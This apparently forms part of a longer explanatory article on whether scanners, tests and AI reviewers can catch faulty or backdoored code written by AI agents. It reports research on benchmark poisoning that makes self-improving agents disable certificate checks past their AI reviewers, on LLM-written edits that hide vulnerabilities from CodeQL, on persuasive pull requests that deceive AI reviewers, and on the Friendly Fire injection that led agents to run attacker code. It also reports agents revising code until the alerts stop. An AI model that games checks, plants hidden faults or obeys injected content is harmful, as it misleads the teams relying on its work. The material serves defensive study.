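A reviewer can read every line of both programs without finding the backdoor. Rebuilding from clean source code does not help, because the code still has to pass through the compromised compiler. A defender needs something the attacker has not touched, such as a build from an independent compiler to compare against. Thompson doubted that anyone could rely on a statement that a program contained no hidden code. "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software," he said (quoted in Roesner and Kohno, 2026, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*).

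### Agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno tested whether something similar can happen to coding agents that produce their own successors. They used three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each keeps its language model unchanged and modifies the harness around it. The agent attempts a benchmark (a set of programming tasks with automatic tests), then uses the record of its attempts to change its own tools or instructions. The process repeats with each new version, often many times.

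The attacker in this scenario controls only the benchmark, which a victim might download in good faith. The poisoned benchmark consisted of five tasks that required fetching data from a web address over a secure connection. A program making such a connection checks the server's certificate to make sure it isn't talking to an impostor. No recognised authority had signed the test servers' certificates, so an agent could pass the tests only by switching the check off. Programmers sometimes do this legitimately for internal servers, so the tasks did not look obviously malicious. A clean version of the benchmark differed only in that its servers had trusted certificates.

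The researchers then gave the resulting agents ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks used ordinary public addresses with valid certificates and gave no reason to skip the check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions in each run switched the check off.

| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 (two runs) | 0 and 0 |
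| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | No run reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | No run reported |

The contaminated SICA and Hyperagents systems had written themselves new instructions about secure connections. Some of these were sensible as worded. For example, SICA with Sonnet 4.5 told its coding component to provide a way to switch off the check "when needed", but the component switched it off every time. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a tool that supplied ready-made code without the check.

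The behavior also carried over to tasks where the connection was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. Both contaminated Hyperagents versions switched off the check in all 15 solutions to such tasks. One Hyperagents version reliably did so even when asked to write a function called "secure_fetch".

SICA has a safeguard that might have stopped this. Three AI reviewers, each with different instructions, examine every change the system proposes to make to itself. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed switching off the check everywhere and objected only to complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the component that proposes changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softening it. The reviewers only asked for simpler guidance, and the instruction was not changed.

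This was a common-mode failure, because the reviewers judged the insecure change largely by its effect on the benchmark score, which made it look like an improvement. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto insecure changes. In the first round it approved the change on the grounds that the insecure code would be confined to test environments, and half of the solutions to the new tasks were then vulnerable. In the next round it objected, and all the solutions were safe. The researchers suggest having the harness enforce a veto regardless of the score.

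### How long the contamination lasted

The researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. Even after evolving on a clean version of the original tasks, SICA and Hyperagents still switched off the check in all 30 solutions, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did so in 28. The insecure instructions and tools no longer affected the score, so the agents were under no pressure to remove them.

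A general security benchmark did no better, leaving between 27 and 30 vulnerable solutions, even though the researchers had added a task on certificate checks. That task did not mention secure connections, so the contaminated instructions often failed to activate, and the agents passed about half the time by luck. The instructions activated again on the new tasks, where the address itself began with "https".

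Only a benchmark that the researchers had designed to counter this particular poison made a large difference, and a defender who didn't know what the poison was could not have written it. The benchmark reduced the number of vulnerable solutions to zero for SICA and Hyperagents and to eight for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction, SICA kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool next to a new, safe one.

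The contaminated agents are only partly comparable to Thompson's compiler. His compiler actively restores its backdoor each time it compiles itself, while the agents kept theirs because nothing penalised it. Also, unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, the contaminated instructions and tools are readable text, so an auditor could in principle find them.

The attack was also much less reliable than Thompson's. The researchers had to rewrite part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions before it worked there, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. The original instructions were to pursue general improvements rather than task-specific ones, which seems to have protected the system by accident. Even after the rewrite, Sonnet 4.5 made tools that were safe by default. With gpt-oss-120b, the system once made an insecure tool but never used it. The attack did succeed against Sonnet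 4.5 in both of the other systems, so the choice of model alone did not determine whether it worked.

The attack's success also depended on the choice of fault. Three kinds, including a missing access check, failed in preliminary tests. A benchmark that required a hidden way to export all of a program's records had an effect in only one run, on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, where 12 of 30 solutions contained the backdoor. Skipping the signature check on login tokens worked better, producing 15 to 43 vulnerable solutions out of 48, depending on the system. The faults that spread were shortcuts that the models had already learned and that caused no visible problems in ordinary use.

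Every task in the poisoned benchmarks pushed towards the same fault. Nobody knows whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect. The three systems are research prototypes, and Roesner and Kohno know of no production code written with them.

In these experiments the fault was plainly visible in the finished code. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary static analysis to easily detect code that unconditionally switches off a certificate check. They also expect attackers to try subtler faults, though some properties that make a fault hard to detect may also make it harder to plant.

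## What scanners and tests can show about the code

A scanner can easily find a disabled certificate check because the fault is visible in a single line that would be wrong in almost any program. Many faults are harder to recognise because some depend on how lines far apart in the code work together, and others are faults only because of what the program is for.

A team might run four kinds of automatic check on a change such as the session fix:

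| Check | What goes in | What the tool computes | What a pass means | What a pass leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | Whether any code breaks a rule, without running it | No rule raised an alert | Faults that no rule describes, and payloads that the program fetches at run time |
| Dependency scanning | The project's packages and their versions | Whether a database lists any of them as vulnerable or malicious | The database had no report on these versions | New attacks, and faults in the project's own code |
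| Functional tests | The program, chosen inputs and expected results | Whether the actual results match | The program did what the tests expect on those inputs | All other inputs, and any behaviour the tests don't examine |
| Fuzzing | The program and a generator of inputs | Whether any input causes a crash or another detectable error | No input tried so far caused one | Harmful behaviour that doesn't look like an error |

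A dependency scan is only as current as its database. It would have passed the malicious LiteLLM versions until somebody's report reached the database.

Fuzzing is good at finding odd inputs that no programmer thought of, such as a file that gives its own length as a negative number, but it is poor at finding one particular value. If a login check also accepts a secret eight-byte password, trying all 2⁶⁴ possible values at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. Modern fuzzers improve on blind guessing by keeping and varying the inputs that reach new parts of the program. But even if a fuzzer hit the secret value, the result would look like an ordinary successful login.

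### Following one value through a program

Data-flow analysis is the most common technique in static security analysis, according to *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 analysers. A widely used form is taint tracking, which follows data that an outsider controls. Cao, Ding and Xu describe its main parts in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026). A source is where untrusted data enters the program, a sink is an operation that such data could make dangerous, and a sanitiser is a step that makes the data safe.

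Suppose the agent's session fix includes a page where users can log out an old device. In simplified form, the code might be:

```
1  device = request.query["device"]
2  command = "DELETE FROM sessions WHERE device = '" + device + "'"
3  database.run(command)
```

Line 1 is a source, because whoever sends the request chooses the value of `device`. The analyser marks that value as tainted. Line 2 joins it to other text, so the analyser marks `command` as tainted too. Line 3 is a sink, because the database runs whatever text it receives. Since the tainted data reaches the sink without passing through a sanitiser, the analyser reports a possible SQL injection and the path from line 1 to line 3. The result would be the same with different variable names or a different author.

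A parameterised query removes the fault:

```
1  device = request.query["device"]
2  database.run("DELETE FROM sessions WHERE device = ?", device)
```

An analyser with a rule for this form of query raises no alert.

Real programs also pass data through libraries, which analysers usually don't examine line by line. Instead, as Cao and colleagues explain, they rely on hand-written summaries of how each function passes data on. If a function has no summary, the analyser treats it as passing nothing on and loses track of the tainted value, which still reaches the sink when the program runs.

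### A missing permission check

The repaired code still has a serious fault. It ends the sessions of whatever device the request names without checking that the device belongs to the person asking, so any user could log out any other user.

The scanner has no basis for flagging the two lines that let a user end someone else's session, because whether they are a fault depends on a policy that appears nowhere in the code. The same lines would be correct in a tool for administrators, who are supposed to end other people's sessions. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing authorisation checks among the faults that pattern-based rules cannot detect. *A Methodology for Analysing Coding Bugs for LLMs and SAST* (Tehrani, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two scanners on 32 snippets with known faults. Together the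 scanners caught 11, and both missed the snippet with broken access control.

A team can write a rule for a scanner to enforce in its own project, for instance that any function deleting sessions must first call the function that checks ownership. But somebody has to realise the rule is needed, and the scanner would still accept a call to an ownership check that doesn't work.

### Rice's theorem

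Even if a team states its policy exactly, no tool can correctly determine for every program whether the program obeys it. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a session. Suppose one could. If we add a line that deletes a session to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes a session exactly when the original finishes. The checker would therefore also reveal whether the original finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

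The theorem does not rule out useful tools. A tool can give correct answers for many programs and report "unknown" for the rest. It can also treat every "unknown" as a failure, which makes a pass reliable but causes false alarms. Programmers can write in a restricted style that is easier to analyse, and it is still possible to prove something about one particular program.

Widely used scanners generally allow both false alarms and missed faults. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, can raise false alarms when it treats risky patterns cautiously, and can miss faults that depend on particular paths, values or conditions at run time. When a taint tracker loses track of a value in a library call, it raises no alert, just as it would for safe code.

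The misses described so far have simpler causes than Rice's theorem. The tools had no rule for the permission check and no summary for the library function, and people can add missing rules and summaries one case at a time.

### How many faults scanners catch in AI-written code

Developers' evaluations of their own scanners are little help in estimating how well the scanners work. Nearly all the analysers in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* were tested on custom benchmarks, and the developers of only 11.8% claimed to have found even one exploitable vulnerability. To measure scanners better, someone needs to establish independently which programs are faulty.

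In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had one reviewer label 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o and a second independently check 108 of them. Each task created an opportunity for one kind of fault, and the reviewers looked only for that kind. They found it in 39% of the programs. CodeQL caught 34% of the faulty programs, and 67% of its alerts were correct. Semgrep, a scanner based mainly on code patterns, caught 54%, and 52% of its alerts were correct.

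Semgrep passed 60% of the programs, almost exactly the share that were secure, but many of the programs it passed were insecure. Overall pass rates are therefore weak evidence of security. For example, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that CodeQL found nothing in 53.6% of 7,696 files attributed to AI tools. Some of those files may still be insecure, and the findings in the other files included harmless issues such as unused variables.

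Detection rates also depend heavily on how researchers choose the faults. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python, on programs from three benchmarks. They used separate security tests, live attacks or an AI judge to determine which of the working programs were insecure. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models, the scanners flagged 4.2% of the insecure programs on the first benchmark, 32.4% on the second and 93.8% on the third. The third benchmark kept only tasks where a scanner had already flagged a model's solution, and even there the scanners flagged secure and insecure programs at almost the same rate.

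Scanners miss some kinds of fault almost completely. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to confirm 90 faults in AI-written programs, then ran scanners on the same programs. CodeQL found none of the faults. Pattern-based scanners flagged two of the programs, but only because of an unrelated rule. In many of the faults, the program calculates a length too large for the space reserved to store that number, so the number wraps round to a small value. This arithmetic alone doesn't trigger CodeQL's overflow rules, which require a traceable path from untrusted data or a known unsafe pattern.

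### AI patches compared with human ones

The SWE-bench dataset pairs real issues from open-source Python projects with the developers' own fixes, so researchers can compare AI-generated patches with human ones. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) made this comparison on more than 20,000 issues. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on the affected files before and after each patch and counted only new alerts. They kept a file's alerts if at least two scanners flagged something new in it, then inspected those alerts by hand.

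| Source of the patches | New alerts | Left after the two-scanner rule | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| The projects' developers | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |

The model introduced about 11 times as many confirmed faults as the other source, but a team that only counted raw alerts would have missed the difference because the two sources produced nearly the same number of alerts.

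The 135 faults affected 131 issues, or about 0.6% of the total. This is far below the 39% in the GPT-4o study, partly because most SWE-bench issues are unlikely to lead to a security fault. The method also counts only faults that at least two scanners detected, so the real number could be much higher.

GPT-5.4 nano, a newer model, introduced three confirmed faults on the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set, compared with nine for Llama 3.3 and two for the developers. These numbers are too small to rank the newer model against the developers. Four agent systems each introduced between two and 44 faults on the same issues. OpenHands had the most, with 44, including 35 in its patches for three issues.

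In one patch, an OpenHands agent was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. It bypassed Django's query builder and wrote an SQL query by hand, using placeholders for the values but pasting the column names directly into the query text. Bandit and Semgrep both flagged the query. This is essentially the fault in line 2 of the first session example, and scanners are good at recognising it.

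### Code that passes its tests and is still unsafe

A functional test can show that a feature works without showing what else the code allows. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between working code and secure code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code and gave coding agents 450 tasks to rewrite it. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden functional tests then checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

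The researchers also checked that their security tests worked. Each test had to fail on the original vulnerable code and pass on the repaired version. It also had to fail on vulnerable code that contained the repair only as a comment, because they had found that some existing tests searched the source text, so a program could pass by including the right comment.

The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at passing both the functional and security tests, at 25.1% of tasks, while the others passed both on 16.4% to 24.7%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in an earlier benchmark of 186 real feature requests. One agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions in 57% of cases but secure ones in only 11.8%.

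Neither result shows how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure, because every task involves a place where a human programmer had made a security mistake. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases. But code that resists a benchmark's attacks may still have other faults.

One task shows how the gap arises. The agent had to write a feature that imports settings from an archive of YAML files, a common text format. By default, the library that reads these files lets a file specify which parts of the program to activate, which an attacker can abuse. Kimi K3 used the default. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests. Both modes give the same result on ordinary files, so a test that uses only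 ordinary files cannot distinguish them.

The agents did best where security is part of careful programming. On memory-safety tasks, which require precautions such as checking that data fits the space reserved for it, 34.3% of their attempts produced code that was both working and secure. The rate was 0.7% on tasks where the program had to withhold certain information. Revealing that information, like the missing permission check, breaks a policy that nobody stated.

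Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate from 24.7% to 46.2%, but the rate for withholding information stayed near the bottom. Tests have the same limitation because somebody has to think of an attack before writing a test for it.

### How much a pass should change a team's confidence

The value of a pass depends on how often faulty changes pass and how often clean ones do. Let p be the share of changes that are faulty, d the share of faulty changes that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean changes on which it raises a false alarm. The chance that a change is faulty, given that it passed, is:

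P(faulty | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and that the scanner raises a false alarm on 20% of the 900 clean ones. The scanner might catch 60% of accidental faults, but only 5% of the faults planted by an adaptive attacker.

| | Scanner catches 60% | Scanner catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that pass | 40 | 95 |
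| Clean changes that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a passing change is faulty | 40/760, about 5% | 95/815, about 12% |

A pass halves the chance of a fault when faults are accidental, but raises it above the original 10% when an attacker plants them, because 95% of the attacker's faulty changes pass and only 80% of clean ones do. In general, a pass is reassuring only if the scanner flags faulty changes more often than clean ones (d > f).

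Scanning can still improve the code, despite the 12% fault rate among changes that pass. If reviewers examine every alert and accept the 180 clean changes that were flagged, 95 of the 995 accepted changes are faulty, or 9.5%. The scanner has helped the team remove five faults, even though passing the scan is no evidence that a change is sound.

Even without an attacker, a pass can be weak evidence that code is safe. By Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 39% to about 32% with CodeQL and about 30% with Semgrep. In tests by Lunghi and colleagues, 41% of all working web applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote were open to attack, compared with about 42% of those that passed. That difference is small enough to be chance, so a pass gave practically no information about whether an application was open to attack.

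### Faults that somebody has chosen

The 5% in the example is an assumption, but Cao and colleagues measured how often an attacker who sees an alert can make it disappear without fixing the vulnerability. They started with 172 cases in which CodeQL had correctly traced untrusted data through a real JavaScript package to a dangerous operation. They showed a language model each alert and asked for an ordinary-looking change to one function that would keep the vulnerability. The model had three attempts per case and no access to CodeQL's rules. In 26.2% of the cases, at least one attempt removed the alert but left the vulnerability in place. Model fees were about $0.51 for each vulnerability hidden.

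The researchers then had the same model tidy up the same functions without showing it the alerts, and CodeQL still flagged every vulnerability it had flagged before. Testing the scanner only on ordinary edits would have made it look completely robust.

Adding two more scanners gave limited help. Of the changes that hid a vulnerability from CodeQL and that the other tools could also analyse, 53% hid it from both of them too. This is another common-mode failure, because the tools were built separately but had similar gaps in how they model libraries.

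CodeQL still reported about three quarters of the vulnerabilities, but Cao and colleagues regard their evasion rates as a minimum, since more attempts or knowledge of the scanner's rules could raise them. An attacker can also choose a fault that scanners already miss, such as a missing permission check, instead of disguising one they recognise. *Poison with Style* (2026) tested Meta's scanner CodeShield on insecure code written by a poisoned model. CodeShield detected none of the code with three kinds of weakness and 75% of the code with a fourth, so an attacker who knew this would avoid the fourth. A detection rate measured on accidental faults is an average over the mistakes that programmers and models happen to make, so it doesn't apply to faults that an attacker chose because scanners miss them.

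A coding agent can weaken the evidence in a similar way without an attacker if it keeps revising its code until the alerts stop. Lunghi and colleagues gave models the scanner's alerts as feedback on their code. With the best of their own methods, the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% on the benchmark built from scanner alerts. But having the model criticise its own code without a scanner raised the share almost as much, to 63.5%.

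The share of programs that worked and raised no alert increased significantly in all 12 comparisons, which covered the three models and four ways of using the alerts. Security as rated by a separate AI judge improved significantly in only two. The judge is an imperfect standard, though it agreed with each of two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

The models also acted on false alarms. On another benchmark, the instructions required a web server to accept outside connections, a setting that one scanner rule flags as risky. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the researchers told them to give the task priority over the alert.

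A scanner can be worth running even if it doesn't stop every attack. Scanners catch the faults that are easiest to plant, including the hand-built query in the Django patch and the disabled certificate check, so an attacker has to put work into finding something that passes. This is a good reason to keep using scanners, though that work can add very little to the attacker's costs, at 51 cents for each hidden vulnerability.

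Trying to get past the checks is riskier for an attacker who can't run them in private, because each failed attempt reaches the team and may reveal the attack. A compromised agent that runs the team's scanner while it works can keep trying without anyone noticing. It therefore makes sense to run the final scan outside the agent's control, with some rules and tests that the agent has never seen. When an alert disappears after a change, the team should also check that the change removed the fault.

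## What AI and human reviewers can show

A scanner had no basis for flagging the missing permission check in the session fix, but a reviewer could notice it by asking what the change is for. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change together with the rest of the project, comments on it and sometimes approves or rejects it. It can compare the code with the developer's request and look for a check that should be there, even if nobody has written a rule for it.

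An AI reviewer infers a change's purpose from the pull request's description, the code comments and the documentation, any of which an attacker may have written. A comment claiming that a value is safe can therefore change the reviewer's verdict, whereas a taint tracker ignores it.

### How many real vulnerabilities AI reviewers find

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 265 vulnerabilities from the history of nine large open-source projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. In nearly every case, a programmer had introduced the fault by accident and the project had merged it. The reviewers received the change that introduced the vulnerability, the programmer's short message about it and the project's code, with no hint about the fault. A reviewer scored only if it explained what caused the vulnerability,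 so a vague warning about the right line did not count.

The researchers confirmed most of the faults by running an attack input on the program as it was before the change, after the change, and after the later repair. The input had to trigger the fault in the second version only.

| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Found in its first comment | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | $3.20 |
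| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded all the comments, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts, which is weak support because both models come from Anthropic. But the researchers checked 50 verdicts by hand, half of them cases where the two models disagreed, and agreed with Opus on 46.

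In 68% of the cases where a reviewer missed a fault, the reviewer commented on a file that contained it but described a different problem. On average, the eight reviewers found 73.1% of memory-safety faults and 51.5% of logic errors, the category closest to a missing permission check. They found 69.6% of the faults that involved one file, but only 38.5% of those that involved five or more.

These figures measure how often reviewers catch a faulty change, but a team also needs to know how often they object to a sound one. When Yang and colleagues showed the reviewers repaired versions of the changes, the top four reviewers made only 4% to 14% fewer comments. Some of those comments may describe other real faults, so not all of them are necessarily false alarms. Still, a team can't tell from the number of comments whether a change contains a serious vulnerability.

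AI reviewers scored lower on another test, which covered bugs in general. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest AI reviewers detected only about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two tests used different reviewers and scoring, so the lower scores don't show that security faults are easier to find.

### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

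A reviewer can reject a dangerous change without finding what makes it dangerous. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let a user supply the identifier of a saved run. Existing code looked up that run without checking that it belonged to the user's project, which gave the user access to other projects. An AI reviewer blocked the change, but only because of a separate concern about how the program displayed secrets. A developer who fixed the display and resubmitted the change would have left the access fault in place.

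Chen and colleagues compared their own reviewer, PRGuard, with CodeRabbit, a commercial product. On 14 changes that lacked a necessary check, each tool blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the actual vulnerabilities. On 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects, each blocked ten. PRGuard gave the correct reason, with evidence from the code, for all ten, while CodeRabbit did so for four. PRGuard had an advantage in the second comparison because the researchers had used it to discover those 12 vulnerabilities.

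A team that counts only blocked changes would rate the two products as equal. An attacker can exploit the difference between them by fixing whatever the reviewer flagged and resubmitting the change.

### When the author's account is part of the attack

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on code changes designed to deceive them. The researchers reversed real security fixes to bring back the original vulnerabilities, then submitted the changes as pull requests with persuasive justifications. They used 15 kinds of justification and tested eight reviewers on 1,062 pull requests. They asked for a review and a decision without mentioning security.

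Reviewers using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 did best, approving at most about 30% of the malicious changes with any kind of account. The other five used Grok Code Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Kimi K2.5. They approved more than 60% with the most effective accounts and about half with the least effective. Weaknesses also varied by model. With one kind of account, Grok Code Fast approved 90% of the changes and DeepSeek V4-Flash only 20%.

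These rates would be lower on an unfiltered set. The researchers started with 2,250 pull requests and kept the 47% that Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had approved in a preliminary run, which raises the rates most for those two models. The benchmark also contains no harmless changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Comparing accounts is more informative because the code stays the same. GLM-5 did worst with one kind of account, but when the changes it had approved with that kind came with other accounts, it rejected more than 80% of them. Some of these reversals may be chance, because each reviewer saw each pull request only once. But GLM-5 could evidently detect many of the faults it approved.

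Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues also got known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026). Hiding the code author's description restored detection in 16 of 32 cases. Hiding commit messages and code comments as well restored it in all but the four cases that had passed without any persuasion.

A reviewer that can't see the author's words doesn't know what a change is meant to do, so it can't notice when the code does something else. A team could run one review on the code alone and another with the description included. For the second, Melo and colleagues suggest that the reviewer first list the author's claims and then test each one against the code, the tests and the project's history.

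### Reviewers that run the code

If an AI reviewer can run commands, an attack on it can compromise the machine it runs on as well as its verdict. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, published an attack it calls Friendly Fire. Its researchers added malicious files to a copy of an open-source library and asked coding agents to test the library's security. The agents ran the attacker's program on the host machine.

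The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code was in auto-mode and Codex in auto-review, two modes in which a classifier decides which commands can run without asking the user. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the other models. In some runs, a newer model detected an inconsistency in the program but ran it anyway. The institute reports many successful repetitions but gives no success rate.

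The AI Now Institute believes that model updates cannot fix the problem, because agents depend on language models that are inherently prone to prompt injection. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted code if the agent can run arbitrary commands or reach critical systems. The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that the exposure is limited, because both modes are opt-in and the attack requires an agent with one of them switched on to review code that the user doesn't control. There were no reports of criminals using the attack.

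The attack succeeded against four models, but a future model might resist it. The limits on the exposure are less reassuring than they sound, because checking other people's code is one of the main reasons to use a security reviewer. A reviewer that can only read files couldn't have run the program, but it also couldn't build the project or test a suspected fault. A sandbox would limit the damage but not make the review trustworthy, since an attacker who controls the reviewer's environment may also be able to write its report.

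### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that 5% of faulty changes defeat both reviewers for a single reason, such as a misleading description that both of them read. On the remaining 95%, each still misses 10% independently. The share that gets past both is then:

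0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0595

This common-mode failure, in which both reviewers share a blind spot, raises the share of faulty changes that get through from 1% to about 6%. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would lower the figure only to 5.1%, and no number of such reviewers could bring it below 5%. An adaptive attacker could make the figure far higher by aiming for the blind spot every time.

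In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a task in missile defence. Most of the programs were very reliable over a million test inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict, because students working separately had gone wrong on the same difficult cases.

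AI reviewers show the same pattern of overlapping misses. Based on the rates in the table, if the top three reviewers in the test by Yang and colleagues missed vulnerabilities independently, all three would have missed just over 1% of them. They actually missed about 10%. All eight reviewers missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities, when independence predicts less than one. This doesn't prove that the models share a flaw from training, because some faults may be hard for any reviewer to find. In either case, a team relying on several reviewers will miss more vulnerabilities than it would if their misses were independent.

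Models also tend to make the same mistakes in other fields. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, so using a second reviewer from another vendor may not help much. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

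Voting doesn't solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted. A team that uses several reviewers should therefore investigate any reviewer's objection instead of going with the majority.

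Changing how a reviewer works may help more than changing the model. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in a harness that Anthropic built for security reviews. It found six of the 23 vulnerabilities that all eight ordinary reviewers, including Opus 5.5 itself, had missed. The reviews cost about ten times as much, and each of the six successful reports contained more than a dozen findings to read. But OpenAI's security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing.

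Even very different reviewers can fail for the same reason, and that reason can lie outside the models. SICA's three reviewers failed this way when they all judged an insecure change by its effect on the benchmark score.

### What human reviewers add

A human reviewer can use information that isn't in the project. If a pull request claims that a maintainer has already approved it, the reviewer can ask the maintainer. People's errors may also be more varied than those of AI models. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI models on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they always erred together), while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The same gap may not exist in code review, but it is a reason to value a person's opinion over another model's.

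This advantage disappears if people accept what the AI gives them. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, were given three programming tasks involving encryption, a database query and a network lookup. Some used a poisoned assistant that generated whole pieces of code on request, some used one that only completed what they were typing, and some had no assistant.

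Developers using the code generator accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% of solutions were vulnerable, compared with 70% to 100% with the code generator. The researchers concluded that such tools can encourage people to copy code without understanding it. The study is small and predates today's coding agents. Its participants were also trying to finish a task, and a colleague who only reviews the code may be more careful.

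The test by Yang and colleagues provides newer, indirect evidence about human review. The projects had merged all 265 faulty changes, so any review they received had failed to stop them. The best AI reviewer found 78.1% of these faults, which suggests that AI review can add a good deal to established projects' existing checks. But the test excludes every fault that the projects' reviewers caught before merging, so it can't show whether AI is better than people overall. Yang and colleagues also can't rule out that some models' training data included the published fixes.

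Large changes are difficult for both human and AI reviewers. Melo and colleagues cite research on Google's Chromium OS in which vulnerabilities became harder to find as a change spread over more files and directories. In the newer test, all eight AI reviewers found a smaller share of the faults in changes that touched more than five files.

Human reviewers also have more code to read. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub's report that monthly commits (saved sets of changes) rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. Merged pull requests approached 130 million a month. Not all of these need a close reading, but few teams have probably doubled their reviewing capacity in four months.

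The AI Now Institute doubts that human oversight would stop attacks like Friendly Fire. It cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement, and of how attention declines with repetition. Anthropic's own documentation refers to "prompt fatigue", which sets in when an agent keeps asking for approval.

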